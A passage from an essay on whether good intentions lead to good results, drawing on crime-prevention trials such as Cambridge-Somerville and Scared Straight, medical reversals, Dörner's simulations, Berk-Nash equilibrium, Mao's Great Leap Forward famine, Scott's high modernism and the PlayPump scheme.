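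McCord also suggested that the boys came to expect help that then stopped, learned to depend on outsiders, or began to see themselves as people who needed rescuing. She found some support for the first explanation. An analysis reprinted in McCord (2009) found more harm among boys who had received more frequent visits and longer treatment. We would expect this if the programme was harmful, but also if counsellors spent the most time on boys who were already in the most trouble. The question has not been settled and, after 80 years, probably won't be.

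### Scared Straight

In "Scared Straight" programmes, teenagers who have broken the law, or seem likely to, visit a prison where inmates try to frighten them by describing, often in brutal terms, what life inside is like. In the best-known version, in New Jersey, the inmates were men serving long sentences who didn't want the teenagers to end up the same way.

*'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviews nine randomised trials of prison visits meant to deter young people from crime. The trials took place in eight American states between 1967 and 1992 and involved 946 young people, nearly all male. In the seven trials with usable figures on later offending, the pooled odds of offending were 1.68 times as high for teenagers who made the visit as for those who did not (95% confidence interval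 1.20 to 2.36).

If 30 in every 100 of these teenagers would have offended without a prison visit, about 42 would offend after one, with an interval from about 34 to about 50. A second method, which allows the effect to vary from place to place, gave an odds ratio of 1.72 (1.13 to 2.62).

One trial randomised participants poorly and another lost track of many of them. Leaving out the first lowers the odds ratio to 1.47 (1.03 to 2.11), leaving out the second raises it to 1.96 (1.25 to 3.08), and leaving out both returns it to 1.68 (1.10 to 2.58). The pooled figures rely on official records, which miss crimes that the police never hear about, and cover only the first measurement after the visit. When the reviewers searched again in December 2011, they found no new trials that qualified, so all of this evidence is from 1992 or earlier.

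Most of the trials were also small, and only two of the seven found a significant increase in crime. The other five also found increases, though not significant ones. If the visits had no effect, the chance of all seven trials finding an increase would be 1 in 128. The evidence against prison visits is therefore stronger than the evidence against Cabot's programme, which comes from one group of boys.

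James Finckenauer, who evaluated the New Jersey programme, thought that some boys had found the inmates glamorous, or had taken the shouting as a dare and gone out to prove they weren't scared. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess.

### Two medical cases

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produced frequent extra beats, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports the results of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested whether this prevented deaths. The investigators first tried the drugs on each candidate and kept only patients whose extra beats responded. They then randomly assigned 755 patients to one of two drugs and 743 to matching placebos.

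Over an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 on the dummy pills (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

The doctors were right that extra beats were a sign of danger and that the drugs suppressed them, but wrong to think that suppressing the beats would remove the danger. People's beliefs can therefore be correct wherever they are able to check them and still lead to the wrong treatment. A doctor looking at a patient's heart tracing would have seen the drug suppressing the extra beats, and if the patient later died, heart disease was the obvious explanation.

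In the second case, many childcare books from the 1940s to the late 1980s told parents to put infants to sleep on their fronts, partly for fear that a baby on its back would choke on vomit. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reviewed the studies to see when the danger could have become clear. It found that the data available by 1970 already showed that the odds of sudden infant death were about 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). It estimates that a systematic review at that time might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the United Kingdom and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

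This evidence comes from comparing babies who died with babies who didn't, because researchers couldn't ethically assign infants at random to a position suspected of killing them. The estimate of lives lost assumes that doctors would have believed the review and parents would have acted on it promptly, which is optimistic given how wide the 1970 confidence interval was. But deaths fell steeply after health campaigns around 1990 told parents to put babies on their backs.

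Before the heart trial, a careful doctor who had read all the available evidence could reasonably have prescribed the drugs. By contrast, a careful reader of the infant studies after 1970 would at least have had serious doubts about the standard advice, but apparently nobody had put the studies together.

### How often do well-meant programmes fail?

These four cases are well known because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how common such failures are. We need collections of trials chosen without regard to their results for that.

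The Campbell Collaboration, a research network, publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. Fifteen of its reviews examine crime prevention aimed at individuals. They cover 574 studies with 645 separate estimates of the effect on crime.

| Effect on crime | Share of the 645 estimates |
|---|---|
| Significantly less crime | about 36% |
| No significant effect | about 61% |
| Significantly more crime | 3.4% (22 estimates) |

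Most of the programmes that failed made no detectable difference. Harm was rare, though the 3.4% is only a rough estimate. About one in forty trials of programmes with no effect will show significant harm by chance, so some of the 22 may be false alarms. But small trials often miss moderate harm, so some harmful programmes are probably in the middle row.

Some harmful results may also never become known. Fifteen of the 22 came from dissertations and unpublished government reports, which a search limited to journals would have missed. In *Cures that harm*, McCord (2003) blames missing evidence of harm partly on a reluctance to accept that good intentions can do damage, which affects what researchers look for and report.

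The risk of harm depended heavily on the type of programme. Two of the seven Scared Straight studies found significant harm, as did 5 of 32 studies of military-style boot camps. None of the mentoring studies did, even though mentoring is the modern programme most similar to Cabot's. Types of programme that work on average can still do harm in particular places. Drug courts, which put addicted offenders into supervised treatment, reduced reoffending by 12% on average across 154 studies, yet they account for 5 of the 22 harmful results.

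*New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) covers 743 medical trials with almost 300,000 patients. Slightly more than half of the new treatments were better than the old ones, and few were much better. On average, a new treatment reduced the risk of death by about 5%.

In the two-option model from earlier, this suggests that medical researchers who back a new treatment have an accuracy only a little above 0.5. But the comparison is demanding, because the new drug usually has to beat the best existing treatment, whereas Cabot's programme only had to beat doing nothing. Doctors are also supposed to run a trial only when they are unsure which treatment is better, so easy choices, such as whether to set a broken leg, never reach this sample.

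### Can experts tell in advance?

If experts could predict which programmes would work, good intentions plus expert advice might be enough. The evidence on this is thin and mixed.

*Cognitive Behavior Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over 10 Years* reports a trial of 999 high-risk men in Liberia. The researchers randomly offered them eight weeks of therapy, $200 in cash, both or neither. Ten years later, men who had received therapy, with or without cash, were about half as likely as the control group to be involved in robbery, drug-selling, street fights and similar behaviour. The result was most robust for therapy with cash. Experts had predicted a far smaller benefit.

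Anyone who knew only about Cambridge-Somerville might have been just as pessimistic. Five years of friendly attention in that programme did no good and may have done harm, whereas eight weeks of therapy in Liberia seem to have changed men's lives for a decade. The Liberian men also met in groups, which counts against any simple theory that bringing offenders together makes them worse.

Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested 54 schemes designed by teams of scientists to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. While they ran, 45% of the schemes significantly increased gym visits. Outside judges couldn't predict which schemes would do best. DellaVigna and Pope (2018) got a more encouraging result in *Predicting Experimental Results*, where 208 academics forecast how well various incentives would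 motivate people doing a dull typing task. The average of their forecasts was quite accurate, and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters.

Experts do seem able to predict some results, particularly when someone pools their opinions and the task is simple. But a typing task lasts a few minutes, while the people who planned Cambridge-Somerville were trying to foresee how a friendship would affect a ten-year-old's life at 45. There is little reason to think any panel could have predicted that accurately.

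### What a trial can't show about intentions

Every trial described here compared a well-meant programme with either no programme or another well-meant one. None tested a programme intended to make things worse, and no ethics committee would allow such a test.

The trials tested only well-meant programmes, which limits what we can learn from them about how much good intentions matter. In the earlier model, that depends on the accuracy of malevolent people as well as benevolent ones. People trying to reduce crime clearly succeeded about 36% of the time and clearly increased it about 3% of the time. We don't know how often people trying to increase crime would manage it, but it would surely be more than 3% of the time. Good intentions could therefore be a useful guide to results even though most well-meant programmes have no measurable effect.

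The Cambridge-Somerville records contain one faint clue about the effects of bad intentions. In the 1950s, Joan and William McCord compared the counsellors' detailed notes on the treated boys' homes with the boys' later criminal records. According to Welsh and colleagues, the McCords found that a boy whose parents both rejected him was very likely to become a criminal at some point. This wasn't a trial of bad intentions, because parents who reject a son don't necessarily wish him harm, and such homes differ from others in many ways. Still, parental rejection seems to have put the boys in more danger than anything Cabot's counsellors did.

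## Does meaning well lead people to correct their mistakes?

A mistaken belief does less damage if the person soon gives it up, and there is a good argument that well-meaning people will, because anyone who wants a result has a reason to find out what produces it. A parent whose baby keeps crying after a feed will try something else, while a babysitter who only wants the hourly fee may ignore the crying. Real concern should therefore make a person's beliefs more accurate over time, and good intentions should predict results better in the long run than they do at first.

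Some people do behave this way, as Richard Cabot did when he paid for a trial that could prove him wrong. Experimental evidence also supports this. *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving* (Buchner, 1995) describes a study by Hesse, Spies and Lüer in which people tried to control an epidemic in a simulated town. The researchers told one group that the disease was smallpox and the other that it was influenza, although the simulation was identical. The smallpox group felt more involved, took more time and controlled the disease better. The most involved participants also analyzed more, which helped them understand how the epidemic worked.

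Aristotle tied good aims to knowledge even more closely. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that virtue makes our goal right and practical wisdom, the ability to work out what to do in a particular situation, makes us take the right steps towards it. A kind child may have what he calls natural virtue, but he compares natural virtue without understanding to a strong body that falls heavily because it cannot see. Full virtue requires practical wisdom, so a person who wants to help but has no idea how is not yet fully good. Aristotle did not think good aims produce this wisdom by themselves. It takes experience, which is why he thought young people could be good at geometry but not practically wise.

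The argument from concern also applies to people who mean harm. A poisoner, for example, has a good reason to find out which jar holds the arsenic. If wanting a result makes people learn, it should make malevolent people more accurate as well as benevolent ones, and leave only indifferent people ignorant.

### Did they ever mean well?

Many people who seem to mean well don't correct their mistakes. Chadwick, for example, believed in the miasma theory until he died. A defender of the argument can reply that someone who doesn't check never really meant well, because anyone who wanted fewer deaths would have checked whether their methods were preventing deaths.

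It is sometimes fair to question the good intentions of someone who doesn't check their beliefs. If a father suspects that a medicine is out of date but gives it to his daughter without looking at the label, we can reasonably doubt how much he cared. The same is true of the shipowner described by the philosopher William Clifford, who stifles his doubts about an old ship and lets it sail.

Applied as a general rule, though, the reply makes the argument true by definition. If we call people well-meaning only once they have checked their beliefs, then all well-meaning people will have checked their beliefs, but we still won't know what a person who sincerely wants to help will do next.

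It is more useful to ask what the person doubted. The father had a suspicion and an easy way to settle it. A mother who cares about her son still doesn't test the milk she pours him, because she has no reason to think anything is wrong with it. So the argument from concern needs another premise, that the person suspects they may be mistaken. Most obstacles to correction remove that suspicion or the evidence that would arouse it.

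### Merton's five sources

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton described five sources of unexpected results from people's actions and pointed out that such results need not be bad.

| Source | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | People have to act before they know enough, and finding out more takes time and effort. | London's crews flushed the sewers months before Snow published his reasons for suspecting the water. |
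| Error | People misjudge the situation, or repeat what worked before when conditions have changed. | A doctor prescribes last year's antibiotic for an infection that now resists it. |
| Immediate interest | People want the first result so badly that they ignore the later ones. | A government caps the price of bread during a shortage, and farmers sow less wheat for the next year. |
| Basic values | People feel bound to act in a certain way, whatever follows. | Puritans worked hard and lived plainly out of religious duty. They grew rich, and wealth undermined the plain living. |
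| Self-defeating prediction | A public forecast changes what people do. | Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer. Socialist preaching then helped workers to organise, which slowed the trend. |

The last two examples are Merton's own.

Caring more should help with ignorance, if someone can find the answer in time, and should help somewhat with error. It can make things worse when the problem is immediate interest. Merton noticed that people who want something intensely are often in a poor state to work out what else will follow from getting it. A minister who can't bear to see bread queues, for example, may not consider next year's wheat. Basic values also block correction, because someone who thinks an act is a duty may not see its bad results as a reason to stop. Marx's prediction is hardly a case of failing to learn, since it might have been sound if he had not published it.

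### Running a country and a town

Merton argued from history and didn't try to measure how common these failures are. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner later watched volunteers fail in these ways as they ran imaginary places on a computer.

Dörner's *The Logic of Failure* describes a simulation set in Tanaland, an invented region of East Africa. Twelve participants were given almost unlimited power and asked to improve the inhabitants' lives over ten simulated years. Most began with obvious ways to help, such as better medical care and more food, and these worked for a while. But as more children survived, the population grew faster than the harvests, and famine followed. Hardly anyone left the inhabitants with a stable food supply.

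The better-known simulation was Lohhausen, a small town with its own watch factory. According to a summary of the book, *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), 48 people each served as mayor for ten simulated years. Buchner explains that the simulation had more than 2,000 linked variables, and that each mayor had eight two-hour sessions and one deliberately vague instruction, to make sure the town prospered. The mayors had to ask the experimenter for any information they wanted and tell him what to change.

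Some towns did well, and others ended up with high unemployment and failing businesses. Dörner (1983), in *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, a lecture on thinking and acting under uncertainty, compared the best mayors with the worst. The best worked out what "prosper" should mean and kept to a few priorities. They made more decisions and backed up each main one with several others, for example by arranging finance for new housing as well as the building work. The worst either reacted to problems as they appeared, dropping each one when a more conspicuous one came up, or became absorbed in a detail. They also spent less time thinking about their own methods.

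According to the summary of the book, the mayors who did poorly proposed explanations and saw no need to test them. The good mayors asked why things had happened and adjusted their measures when the results were disappointing.

Failure also made some participants cruel. Dörner reports that participants in his simulations threatened to execute workers for sabotage when factory output fell, and that one turned a village into a forced-labour camp behind barbed wire. Another participant responded to news of a famine by saying that the people would have to tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren. Others developed headaches, missed appointments or wanted to debate the purpose of the experiment.

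Dörner writes in *The Logic of Failure* (quoted in the blog post *vox homer*, 2011) that it is far from clear whether "good intentions plus stupidity" or "evil intentions plus intelligence" has done more harm. He argues that people who are sure they mean well have few qualms about pursuing their goals, so incompetence that might have stayed harmless becomes dangerous. The simulations fit this claim but can't confirm it, because Dörner never asked participants to harm Lohhausen. They were also pursuing a goal he had given them, although he says most soon took it very seriously.

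There are also doubts about what separated the good mayors from the bad. Dörner reported that intelligence and education made no difference. In *Complex Problem Solving*, Dörner and Funke (2017) say that staying calm and switching easily between analysis and a broader view predicted success in Lohhausen. But Buchner notes that later studies found mixed results on intelligence, and that the Lohhausen researchers gave some of their personality questionnaires after the task. People who have just done well tend to describe themselves as in control. It may also be easier to stick to priorities and reflect on your methods when your town isn't collapsing. When the psychologist Putz-Osterloh had people reflect on their decisions in similar simulations, they did no better than anyone else.

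Buchner describes an experiment by Beckmann on why people fail to learn. Everyone controlled a system that followed the same equations. Some saw it as a machine with three dials and three gauges, while others saw a cherry tree, for which they set the water, light and warmth and watched the numbers of cherries, leaves and insects. The people with the machine learned how it worked, but the people with the tree learned nothing. Buchner's explanation is that they already had ideas about trees and held on to them even when they could see that the tree wasn't behaving as they expected.

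### The healer who treats everyone

Beckmann's participants at least had the evidence in front of them. Often a mistaken belief leads people to act in ways that hide the evidence against it.

Suppose a healer gives a herbal drink to everyone with a certain fever, and 80 in every 100 recover. He believes that only 50 would recover without it, so he thinks he saves 30. In fact 90 would, so the drink prevents 10 recoveries. He never finds out, because he never leaves anyone untreated. Treating more patients only confirms that about 80% of treated people recover. His patients' thanks wouldn't reveal his mistake either, just as the Cambridge-Somerville men's fond memories of their counsellors didn't show that the counsellors had helped.

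The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo described such traps in general terms in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (2016). A person chooses what looks best given their beliefs, sees the evidence their choices produce, and settles on the explanation that fits it best among those they are willing to consider. If that explanation leads them to make the same choices again, they are in equilibrium and have no reason to change. The name combines John Nash's idea of equilibrium with a 1966 result by the statistician Robert Berk, who showed that a learner whose hypotheses are all false comes to believe the one closest to the truth as evidence accumulates.

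In symbols, let *x* be an action (treat or don't treat) and *y* a result (the patient recovers or doesn't). The true probability of *y* after *x* is *Q*(*y* | *x*). Each hypothesis *θ* that the person considers gives its own probability, *Q*θ(*y* | *x*). If the person takes action *x* with frequency *σ*(*x*), the misfit between a hypothesis and the evidence is

*K*(*σ*, *θ*) = Σₓ *σ*(*x*) Σᵧ *Q*(*y* | *x*) ln [*Q*(*y* | *x*) / *Q*θ(*y* | *x*)].

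The misfit is zero if the hypothesis gives the right probabilities for every action the person takes, and it grows as they get worse. A pattern of behaviour *σ* is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief *μ* about the hypotheses that meets two conditions:

1. Every action the person takes is the best available, given *μ*.
2. *μ* gives weight only to hypotheses with the smallest possible *K*(*σ*, *θ*).

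Each hypothesis the healer considers is a pair of recovery rates, *a* for treated patients and *b* for untreated ones. He treats everyone, so *σ*(don't treat) is zero and *b* drops out of the formula. The misfit is smallest when *a* is 0.8, whatever *b* is. However many patients he sees, he therefore gets no evidence against his belief that *b* is 0.5, and because of that belief he keeps treating everyone. Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. The true pair of rates is among his hypotheses, and he would find it if he regularly left one patient in twenty untreated.

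A misspecified model is harder to correct. Suppose the healer is open-minded about how severe the fever is but certain that the drink adds 30 percentage points to the recovery rate. One year the herbs run short and he can treat only half of his patients. The true recovery rates are still 80% with the drink and 90% without it, but every hypothesis he considers has untreated patients doing worse. The best-fitting one puts the rates at about 91% with the drink and 61% without it, so he still recommends the drink. Anyone who compared the two tallies would see that this can't be right, so the model best describes people who never make the comparison, perhaps because they explain each case as it comes, for example by deciding that an untreated patient who recovered can't have been very ill.

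One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Whatever the instructor says, an unusually bad performance tends to be followed by a better one, and an unusually good one by a worse one. The instructor overlooks this and concludes from long experience that criticism works and praise does harm. Some people with a mistaken model never reach an equilibrium and instead keep switching from one wrong belief to another. Researchers have since applied the same framework to AI systems.

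Caring more about patients does not necessarily make a healer quicker to test his treatment. Suppose he is 95% sure that half of untreated patients recover, and gives a 5% chance to the true figure, 90%. Leaving 20 patients untreated should be enough to tell which is right, but he expects about 5.6 fewer of them to recover if he does. Learning that the drink is harmful would let him gain 10 recoveries in every 100 later patients, but he thinks there is only a 5% chance of that. The test is therefore worthwhile only if he expects to see more than about 1,120 patients afterwards. Caring twice as much about each patient doubles the weight he gives to both the expected losses and the expected gains, so it doesn't change his decision. If he were less certain, and thought the two figures equally likely, 40 later patients would be enough to justify the test. A healer who thinks only of the patient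 in front of him will never run it, however kind he is, because the gains he expects from it go to later patients.

### Moral incompetence

*Moral Incompetence* (Morton, 2006) describes people who have the evidence but don't notice it. Morton's example is Ruth, a professor who has to tell a student, Sam, that he has passed an exam but that the department doubts he is suited to research. She tries to be kind, sees that he is upset, reassures him that he would get good references for law school, and leaves to teach a class. Sam becomes suicidal. Morton supposes that this sort of thing keeps happening to Ruth, and that she doesn't realise because she is too confident in her good intentions to pay much attention to the results.

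Morton uses *moral incompetence* to mean a tendency to bungle moral problems that is compatible with being kind, brave and responsible. It differs from bad luck because it repeatedly produces the same kind of failure. He also distinguishes it from impracticality, such as a bad memory or poor planning. Ruth may generally judge people's reactions well, and go wrong only when she has to balance someone's feelings against an official duty. He compares this to riding a unicycle, which some people with good balance and coordination can't do because it requires a particular combination of abilities. Moral incompetence also isn't a vice, because we would want to take Ruth aside and tell her how she comes across, but we wouldn't want her to have different aims.

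In an example that doesn't involve hurting other people, Morton describes Teresa, who withdraws from a competition for promotion because a colleague badly wants the job. She does this even though Teresa herself may have children to support and may not get another chance. Morton thinks giving in to generosity on an important matter can be as much of a mistake as giving in to selfishness.

Morton also suggests that high-principled people may be especially prone to such failures, because of what he calls "the blinding effect of moral conviction". His example is Woodrow Wilson, the American president, who wanted the United States to join the League of Nations after the First World War. Wilson could probably have got a weaker version of the treaty through the Senate, but he refused to compromise and the treaty failed. Morton thinks that Wilson's certainty made any compromise look worthless to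 him, kept him from seeing that his opponents had principles too, and led him to overestimate his power to persuade the public.

The everyday cases are more convincing than Wilson's. As Morton says, Wilson was ill and exhausted by then, and politicians with no principles also misjudge the Senate. Morton admits that he may have Wilson's character wrong, and that in most real cases it is almost impossible to tell a specifically moral incompetence from a general one. His best point is that people choose confident leaders, and confident people are less likely to know where their competence ends.

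### Does moral conviction make people ignore evidence?

Psychologists have tested something close to Morton's suggestion, often with evidence about the death penalty. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it didn't. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and both sides reported that reading the two studies had strengthened their views.

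The second finding has not held up well. Lord and his colleagues had asked people how much their views had changed instead of measuring the change. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Guess and Coppock randomly varied the evidence that much larger groups received about capital punishment, gun control and the minimum wage. People on both sides tended to move towards whatever the evidence supported. Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) tested factual corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that made people more convinced of the false claim.

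Those experiments compared people by their opinions and politics, and strong opinions aren't always moral ones. Liu and Ditto looked at morality directly in *What Dilemma?* (2013) and found that people who thought an act inherently wrong also tended to think it didn't work. The link was stronger among people with greater moral conviction. Reading an essay about whether executions are right or wrong also changed people's beliefs about the costs and benefits of executions, though the essay contained no information about either. People whose moral views shape their factual beliefs in this way will find it hard to discover that something they think right is doing harm.

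In *Making It Moral* (2016), Luttrell and colleagues led some participants to see an opinion they already held as a moral one, and others to see theirs as based on something else, such as practicality. In two experiments, the first group changed their minds less after reading an argument against their view. Moral conviction therefore seems to make people harder, but not impossible, to persuade. When Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty challenged people's moral views in a 2019 study, moral arguments worked better than practical ones. This is a problem for anyone hoping to correct a factual mistake, because the evidence that a well-meant programme has failed is usually practical.

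## What changes when the mistaken person or body has power over many?

The healer in the earlier example could harm only the patients who came to him. If he became minister of health and ordered every clinic to give out his drink, he would be as kind and mistaken as before, but his error would reach everyone in the country who caught the fever. Patients who distrusted the drink could no longer go to another healer, and complaining might get them into trouble. Clinic staff would have a reason to tell the minister what he hoped to hear. And since no clinic would try anything else, nobody would have a comparison that could expose the mistake.

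Power over many people can make a mistake more harmful without making mistakes more frequent. Suppose 1,000 villages must each choose between two ways of farming, and the people choosing are right 70% of the time. If the villages decide separately, about 700 will choose well, and the number will almost always fall between 650 and 750. If one official with the same accuracy decides for all of them, either every village does well (a 70% chance) or every village does badly (a 30% chance). The average is 700 in both cases. But when villages choose separately, the 300 or so that fail can buy food from their neighbours and copy them the next year. When the official chooses wrongly, no village has grain to sell or a better method to copy.

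### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, launched a campaign to outproduce Britain and reach communism before the Soviet Union (Association for Asian Studies, *China's Great Leap Forward*). The Party moved peasants into large communes with shared kitchens and told them how to farm.

One of the new methods was close planting. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist whose ideas scientists later discredited, taught that plants of the same species don't compete with one another. According to the encyclopaedia article *Great Chinese Famine*, the authorities tripled the density of seedlings and then doubled it, to six times the original. Crowded plants do compete for light, water and nutrients, so many grew badly. A farmer who was free to plant one field the old way and one the new way could have found this out in a season.

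Mao also tried to wipe out sparrows. Farmers had told him that the birds ate grain, so he put them on a list of four pests, with rats, flies and mosquitoes. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how biologists objected that sparrows also eat the insects that attack crops, and feed large numbers of them to their young. Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned Mao that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, but pests broke out and he had to import sparrows. Mao went ahead. People smashed nests and eggs, and banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they died of exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

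Insects then spread through the countryside. In November 1959 the Academy sent Mao a report with detailed data on what sparrows eat, and in March 1960 he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list. Zhu and others had anticipated the campaign's second-order effects, so VoxDev is too generous to Mao when it calls the campaign's logic "not irrational on its face" and blames a failure to anticipate them.

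Frank and colleagues had no county-level counts of China's sparrows, so they used environmental conditions to estimate how well each county suited them. Before the campaign to kill sparrows, this score had no relation to harvests. Afterwards, for each standard deviation increase in the score, rice yields fell by an extra 5.3% and wheat yields by an extra 8.7%. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to pests, did better in the counties that had suited sparrows. The researchers attribute about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields, and nearly two million deaths, to the killing of sparrows. Counties that suited sparrows may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the result held when the researchers controlled for several such differences, including steel production and the use of farm machinery.

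### Grain on paper

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) puts the famine's death toll at between 16.5 and 45 million, so killing the sparrows accounts for between 4% and 12% of the deaths. Far more people died because the state took the food they had grown.

Officials who reported a poor harvest risked punishment as "rightists", and those who reported a huge one hoped for promotion. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective*, they competed to send in fantastic figures, and the state based its share on them. If the state takes 30% of the harvest and a village that grew 100 tonnes reports 200, the state collects 60 tonnes and leaves the village with 40, instead of the 70 it would have kept with an honest report.

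In a review of *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a collection of Party documents edited by Zhou Xun, the political scientist Thomas Bernstein (2013) reports that the state seized 39.7% of the grain crop in the 1959–60 season. Although the harvest had fallen sharply, the state kept a record 28% after selling some grain back to the countryside. Meng and her colleagues found that during the famine, unlike in other years, more people died in rural areas that grew more food per person. They blame a system that took a larger share from productive areas and couldn't adjust when harvests fell.

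People did try to tell the leadership. The documents Bernstein reviews include six cases in which local officials intercepted letters to Mao or Party committees. One county Party secretary in Guizhou ordered the police to withhold 100 letters, and a propaganda official who had written to Mao about mass starvation ended up doing hard labour. In Shizhu County, Sichuan, some villagers walked to other counties to post their letters. Investigators later judged that what ordinary people there had written was "fairly accurate".

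Death estimates vary widely, partly because many deaths went unrecorded and researchers disagree about how many people would have died anyway. Bernstein gives national death rates of 10.8 per 1,000 in 1957 and 25.4 in 1960. In a country of about 660 million people, that difference comes to roughly 9.6 million extra deaths in 1960 alone.

The China scholar Perry Link calls the Great Leap Forward famine the first Chinese famine with no particular location, because a government policy caused it and it spread across the whole country. But its severity varied widely between provinces. In 1960 the death rate was 68.6 per 1,000 in Anhui and 12.3 in Shaanxi, so a great deal must have depended on local conditions and on how local officials carried out their orders.

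### Did China's leaders mean well?

The grain quotas are good evidence that the leaders believed in the sparrow campaign. Frank and colleagues found that quotas rose in counties where the habitat suited sparrows, as we would expect if the government thought killing the birds would bring bigger harvests there.

Mao also showed some concern for the hungry. An earlier article by Bernstein, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), describes how Mao condemned officials in late autumn 1958 for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food. He recognised that political pressure on those officials was a major cause of this treatment. The following spring he worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation.

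In July 1959, the defence minister Peng Dehuai criticised the Great Leap Forward at a Party meeting in Lushan. Mao purged him and revived the campaign, with a new and extremely harsh drive against rightists. Bernstein thinks Mao essentially forgot about starvation from then until October 1960, when he learned that hunger and violence had killed more than a million people in a single prefecture. Mao was deeply shocked and blamed lower-level officials.

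Mao's most notorious remark came at a meeting in March 1959, when he said that if food ran short, half the population should be left to die so the rest could "eat their fill". Some scholars read this as a willingness to accept mass death. Bernstein reads it as hyperbole, since Mao worried about far fewer deaths at other times, but thinks it may have encouraged subordinates to take grain from starving people. At the same meeting, Mao said peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the grain, which suggests he was thinking about revolt at least as much as hunger.

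Bramall (2011) uses county records in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* to argue against placing responsibility for the famine squarely on Mao and the Party leadership, though he accepts that zeal at the top contributed significantly. Many local officials seem to have resisted. The Party later admitted that it had wrongly labelled 70% of some 3.65 million officials as rightists, and Bernstein infers that many of them must have refused to join the violence or opposed it in some way.

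In early 1958 Mao probably meant well: he wanted bigger harvests and a richer country, and was wrong about how to get them. Good intentions and mistaken beliefs don't explain his conduct after Lushan. By then he knew that people had starved and that political pressure was part of the reason, and he chose to protect his campaign from criticism.

### Scott's four conditions

*Authoritarian High Modernism*, a chapter of the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), treats such disasters as the work of people who wanted to improve the human condition. His examples include Lenin, the architect Le Corbusier and Julius Nyerere, the Tanzanian president who moved millions of peasants into planned villages. Scott thinks that the worst failures need four conditions:

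1. The state has made society *legible*, with maps, censuses and standard measures that let officials see it from a distance and rearrange it.
2. Its leaders believe in *high modernism*, an excessive confidence that scientific planning can redesign how people live and work.
3. The state is authoritarian, and willing to force its designs on people.
4. Civil society, meaning the groups outside government that might resist, is too weak to do so, often after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse.

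In a passage reprinted in *High Modernism*, Scott says that ambitious planners and good maps become potentially lethal only when combined with an authoritarian state. Many governments have both, but voters, courts and newspapers get in the planners' way.

Scott opens with the example of German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters who cared mainly about timber replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew well. Later ones did badly because the foresters had cleared away undergrowth and dead wood, which kept the soil fertile but didn't appear in their accounts. Scott thinks planners generally lose practical local knowledge this way because it is hard to write down.

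One criticism is that economists had said much of this before. The introduction to Scott's *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State* says that he denies any affinity with Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek but ends up supporting their case against central planning. Hayek had argued that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. *Book Review and Analysis* (2025) notes a reason for Scott to keep his distance, which is that he wasn't an uncritical supporter of free markets and thought big companies simplify the world much as states do.

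A more serious problem is that Scott chose his cases because they failed. States have also mapped cities and forced changes on them with good results, as Parliament did when it built London's sewers. His book can show what some disasters have in common, but not how often large schemes end in disaster.

The sparrow campaign also fits Scott's account less well than close planting does. According to the blog post *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), Scott blames a combination of epistemic arrogance and authoritarian power. But in this case the mistaken belief came from farmers, and scientists urged caution. Local knowledge can be wrong, and a leader can be arrogant by overruling experts as well as by trusting them too much. The third and fourth conditions better explain why the mistake spread across a whole country.

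### PlayPumps

Donors can't use the police to enforce their decisions, but the people who depend on them can't vote them out. In the 2000s several charities and governments backed the PlayPump, a merry-go-round that pumped water from a borehole into a tank as children spun it. Advertisements on the tank were supposed to pay for repairs.

According to FRONTLINE/World's *Southern Africa*, US First Lady Laura Bush announced $16.4 million for the scheme in 2006, most of it from the United States government and the foundation of America Online co-founder Steve Case and his wife Jean. The backers planned to raise more than $60 million by 2010. UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump® Water System as an Appropriate Technology* (2007) gives the target as 4,000 pumps in ten countries, serving up to 10 million people.

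That target required each pump to serve 2,500 people. If each person needed 15 litres a day, a common minimum in emergencies, a pump would have to deliver 37,500 litres a day. The promoters said it could produce up to 1,400 litres an hour, so children would have had to spin it at full output for almost 27 hours to pump one day's water. In Mozambique, people told UNICEF that filling a 2,500-litre tank took about four hours, and at that rate a day's water would have taken 60 hours.

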